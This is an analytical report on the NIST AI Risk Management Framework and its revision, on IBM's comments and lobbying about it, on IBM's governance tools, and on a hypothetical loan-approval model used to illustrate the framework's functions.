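NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions:

- Govern applies to the whole company. It covers policies, staff training, an inventory of AI systems, and who answers for which risks.
- Map applies to one system. The team works out what the system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong, and makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.
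- Measure is the testing, both before release and while the system is in use.
- Manage is what the company does about the results. It decides whether to release the system, deals with the worst risks first, and keeps a way to switch the system off.

The functions contain 72 short statements, each describing a desired outcome. One is that the company has tested the system for fairness and bias and recorded the results. NIST does not intend the list as a checklist, and a company may use only the parts it wants.

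The tests in the measure function assess seven traits of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias controlled. These traits can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate when data are scarce. NIST leaves the company to resolve such trade-offs openly.

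NIST also does not define how much risk is acceptable. It advises companies to stop developing or using a system with unacceptable risks, such as one already causing severe harm, until they can manage those risks. But where no law or industry rule sets a limit, the company decides what counts as unacceptable.

Profiles adapt this general scheme to a particular setting, such as hiring. A company can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then compare them to find the gaps. The generative AI profile from July 2024 applies across industries. NIST describes it as a guide that covers the risks specific to generative AI and suggests ways to handle them.

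### The revision after the AI Action Plan

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a NIST notice. The notice still listed the revision as in progress on 24 August 2026. NIST's original schedule required a formal review only by 2028.

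Taken literally, the White House's instruction to NIST would leave most of the framework unchanged. It applies most clearly to a category under the govern function that prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". None of the 72 statements mentions misinformation or climate change by name, though one deals with the environmental impact of training and running models. The White House did not tell NIST to drop the fairness trait or bias testing. NIST could still interpret the instruction broadly, and whether it does will be clear only from the new text.

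The change conflicts with IBM's 2021 statement to NIST that a more diverse and skilled workforce can help reduce AI risks. IBM gave the framework its warmest praise in February 2025, five months before the plan, so it was praising the original version.

### What IBM asked NIST to write

IBM (2021) submitted comments in response to NIST's first request for information. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi signed them. IBM advised NIST to start with practical questions, such as how to assess risk, and address technical ones like explainability later.

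IBM also attached a paper on how to create FactSheets, the documents its researchers had proposed for describing AI services, and recommended that NIST study the method. PAI answered the same request in August 2021 and cited ABOUT ML, its documentation project, which had borrowed questions from the FactSheet. NIST therefore received IBM's idea from both IBM and PAI. The final framework includes a great deal about documentation, but its main text does not name FactSheets, and other commenters could easily have asked for documentation too.

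IBM had mixed success with the definitions it proposed. It wanted NIST to state that transparency does not oblige a company to reveal source code or trade secrets. In its milder final text, NIST advises companies to consider "the need to safeguard proprietary information". IBM proposed a single definition of explainability, whereas NIST separated how a system reached a decision from what the decision means to the person using it. IBM also wanted governance to cover only how companies test, monitor and defend their safeguards. NIST's govern function is much wider and includes company culture and the responsibility of senior executives.

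IBM's comments on the first full draft (IBM, 2022) are a better test of influence because IBM asked for specific changes to the text.

| IBM's request in April 2022 | NIST's text of January 2023 | Did NIST agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that risk depends on how bad the harm is | Defines risk by probability and by the "magnitude or degree" of the consequences | Yes |
| Call those who develop AI "providers" and those who deploy it "owners" | Separates design, development and deployment tasks, but calls everyone an "AI actor" | In substance |
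| Place society-wide risks outside the framework's scope | Covers harm to society, the environment and the planet | No |
| Replace map, measure and manage with design, development and deployment | Keeps map, measure and manage | No |
| Include transparency about how people will use a system's output | Includes a record of how people may use and oversee the output | Mostly |

IBM had suggested adding either "magnitude" or "degree of" to the definition of risk, and NIST used both. But NIST credits the surrounding passage to an international risk standard and a White House budget office circular, so IBM or someone else may have prompted the change.

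NIST's refusal to follow IBM on society-wide risks is more informative. IBM argued that a company can best deal with clear, observable risks from its own systems, and that wider risks belong in a larger conversation. This approach would have spared companies some of their hardest questions. NIST instead kept impacts on society among the things a company should map. NIST sometimes followed IBM's advice, but it did not write the framework to suit IBM.

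In the same comments, IBM said it looked forward to contributing a profile. An index of IBM policy papers lists one called *IBM's Approach to Implementing the NIST AI RMF*, dated 26 September 2023. The title implies that IBM uses the framework but doesn't show how.

IBM commented again in June 2024, on the draft of the generative AI profile. Its submission was one of about 80 that NIST lists.

### What IBM told the White House and Congress

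IBM made its fullest case for the framework in a letter of 28 February 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing the AI Action Plan. The letter, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), treats the framework largely as a foreign policy tool. IBM argued that the framework had helped persuade allies to adopt "more pro-innovation governance approaches to AI", and that the United States should keep using it for this purpose. IBM also wanted NIST to keep promoting industry-led standards. The slides for Schlenoff's 2026 keynote on NIST's AI programmes quote IBM's endorsement.

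In the letter, IBM also asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws and would not require companies to undergo outside audits. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found that overriding state laws was among the common themes of the submissions it reviewed.

IBM's position on testing had softened by 2025. In 2021, its list of obligations for companies that develop high-risk AI included "requiring bias testing and bias mitigation" for uses such as law enforcement. In 2025 it suggested "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)", along with bias testing and openness about the results. IBM had not asked for compulsory outside audits in 2021 either, but its language then was closer to a legal duty.

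IBM has backed legislation less consistently. In October 2024 it signed a letter from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ITI and ARI (2024) urged Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law by the end of that year, and to fund research and pre-release testing of AI systems. More than 60 organisations signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

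The letter supported a House bill and a Senate bill that committees had already approved. Neither gave the institute a legal basis. In February 2026, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell revived the Senate bill. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), the revived bill would authorise the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop voluntary standards with industry. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Young's office, quotes five supporting organisations, not including IBM, and four of the five had signed the 2024 letter.

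Another bill would go further and require federal agencies to use the AI RMF. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2023, and a House version followed in January 2024. The requirements would also apply to companies that sell AI to the government, according to Mayer Brown's *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024). Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues introduced the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House on 14 May 2026.

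There is no sign that IBM endorsed this bill. *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), from Senator Jerry Moran's office, quotes praise from Microsoft, Hugging Face and Workday, a business software company that calls itself an early adopter of the framework. IBM could have supported the bill privately or been slow to answer a request for a quotation. Still, the bill would make part of the framework mandatory for government suppliers, while IBM has publicly supported it as a voluntary document.

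### What IBM does with the framework

In 2021, before the framework existed, IBM told NIST about its AI Ethics Board, a central, multidisciplinary body that reviews policies, research and products, and looks more closely at uses that raise particular concerns. IBM also described its standard reviews of the design and security of new products.

In late 2022, IBM's privacy office upgraded an internal system called PIMS to keep central records on data privacy and on AI systems from design to everyday use. The system runs on IBM's OpenPages software, according to IBM's *Building trust in AI*. An IBM case study (2023) describes this kind of work as an extension of "the company's trustworthy AI framework" and as preparation for regulation.

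These practices resemble parts of the Govern function in NIST's framework, but that does not show that IBM adopted them because of the framework. The ethics board was already operating when NIST asked for its first round of comments, and IBM upgraded PIMS shortly before NIST released version 1.0. IBM could have used NIST's drafts while designing the system, but IBM would need to confirm that.

The clearest link between the framework and an IBM tool is software from IBM Research that connects several catalogues of AI risks, including IBM's AI Risk Atlas and NIST's. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which is free and open-source. A user enters a planned use of AI, and the software estimates the likely risks and suggests ways to reduce them. It also records how entries in the catalogues relate, so a company that has used IBM's list can find the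 matching items in NIST's. This makes the framework easier to apply, mainly in the map function.

IBM's commercial product, watsonx.governance, is less closely linked to the framework. Futurum Group's *IBM watsonx.governance Tackles AI Risk Management* (2023) reported that IBM began to release the wider watsonx platform in July 2023, with watsonx.governance due later that year. IBM markets the product for transparency, explainability, bias and risk management, which overlap with NIST's list of traits of trustworthy AI. It therefore suits some of the framework's tasks, but a customer could use it for something else entirely.

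There is little evidence that adopting the framework changes what companies do, and none specific to IBM. In version 1.0, NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged companies to judge for themselves whether it had helped. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives, which depend on senior managers. The chief executive of the AI company Moveworks told a House hearing that the company follows many of the framework's recommendations, according to News From The States. This testimony is self-reported and doesn't show whether Moveworks would have done the same things without the framework.

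A product that IBM delayed, altered or dropped because of an assessment under the framework would be convincing evidence. A comparison of IBM's current and target profiles, with dates, would also help.

### An illustration: a loan-approval model

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses IBM's tools to train a model on records of its past loans, so that the model can approve or refuse personal loans.

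| Function | Evidence the bank needs | IBM tool or document that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A policy on AI models, an entry in the bank's inventory, a named executive who takes responsibility | OpenPages, for central records |
| Map | The model's purpose, the people it affects, the cost of wrong decisions, the source of any data the bank bought | A FactSheet for the purpose and data; Risk Atlas Nexus for a first list of risks |
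| Measure | Accuracy on realistic applications, results for different groups, explanations of decisions, privacy and security tests | AI Fairness 360 for bias; AI Explainability 360 for explanations; a FactSheet for the results |
| Manage | A decision on release, a list of remaining risks, monitoring, a way to appeal, a way to switch the model off | watsonx.governance, for monitoring |

During mapping, the bank recognizes that the model may reject applicants who would have repaid or approve applicants who will not. It also notices that its records show repayment only for people who received loans, so it knows little about those its staff turned away.

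Suppose the tests then show that the model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. The second group's approval rate is three-quarters of the first's. This could reflect real differences in income and debt, or the model could be repeating old prejudices in the bank's decisions. Fairness software can calculate the gap and help the bank compare applicants with similar finances. The bank has to use the law and its own policy to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because neither the software nor the framework can determine that.

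The bank must then decide how to respond, such as by retraining the model, having staff review every refusal, or giving up on the project. If it goes ahead, it should record the remaining risks, watch whether the gap grows, and let applicants challenge a decision. NIST also wants people who did not build the model to take part in regular assessments. IBM's software can store their findings but cannot ensure that the assessors are independent.

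A bank would already know much of this routine. In its 2021 comments, IBM praised the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of financial models as effective "soft law", which lacks the force of legislation. NIST's companion playbook to the framework refers readers to a similar handbook from another US bank regulator. The framework might therefore change less at a bank than at, say, a recruitment firm that has never had to check a statistical model.

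### Whether IBM's support is self-interested

IBM has a commercial interest in AI governance. In *Resources for crafting policies around AI Governance*, posted on IBM's community site, Sample (2023) offered help to people writing AI policies and told them that IBM's watsonx.governance software could handle many of the issues. An article IBM (2024) sponsored on a news site for government managers urged federal agencies to set up a governance framework for generative AI. A critic could fairly say that IBM recommends a voluntary framework and sells the software for following it.

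But sales of compliance software do not explain why IBM wants the framework to stay voluntary, because companies are more likely to buy such software when the law requires them to comply. Fifty different state laws would increase demand further, yet IBM asked Congress to override them.

IBM's position makes more sense given that it also develops AI and would itself have to obey the rules. It sells records and tests that customers run for themselves, and it opposes compulsory audits by outsiders. In 2021 it also wanted any requirement for an impact assessment before release to focus on a system's owner. In the loan example the owner is the bank, so IBM's customer would have the duty and a reason to buy IBM's software. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the bank knows how it will use the model and IBM may not. NIST also observes that developers may not know how a model will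 be used, but it concludes that everyone involved shares responsibility for the risks.

IBM publicly argues that governments should regulate uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the underlying technology. A model's errors do little harm when it helps a bank draft memos, but could prevent someone from buying a home if the same model decides on mortgages. IBM would focus controls on such "consequential" decisions, and only where existing law leaves a gap. It accepts some new legal duties, including telling people when they are dealing with AI and disclosing which datasets a model was trained on.

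This is a good argument for treating the loan model more strictly than the memo writer. It works less well for dangers from a model's general abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because people who would misuse a model will not carry out an impact assessment. In 2025 IBM answered that there was little evidence of such risks from open models. IBM cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which, in IBM's summary, found that leading models gave biological attackers no advantage over simple web searches. Models have improved a lot since then, so that finding is poor support for a policy today. The company also releases its own models openly and would lose from limits on open models.

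Even for loans, IBM's argument about risk supports only part of the company's position. It is a reason to regulate high-risk uses more heavily, but not a reason to let companies check themselves. Congress could accept the argument in full and still require an independent audit of every model that decides who gets a mortgage.
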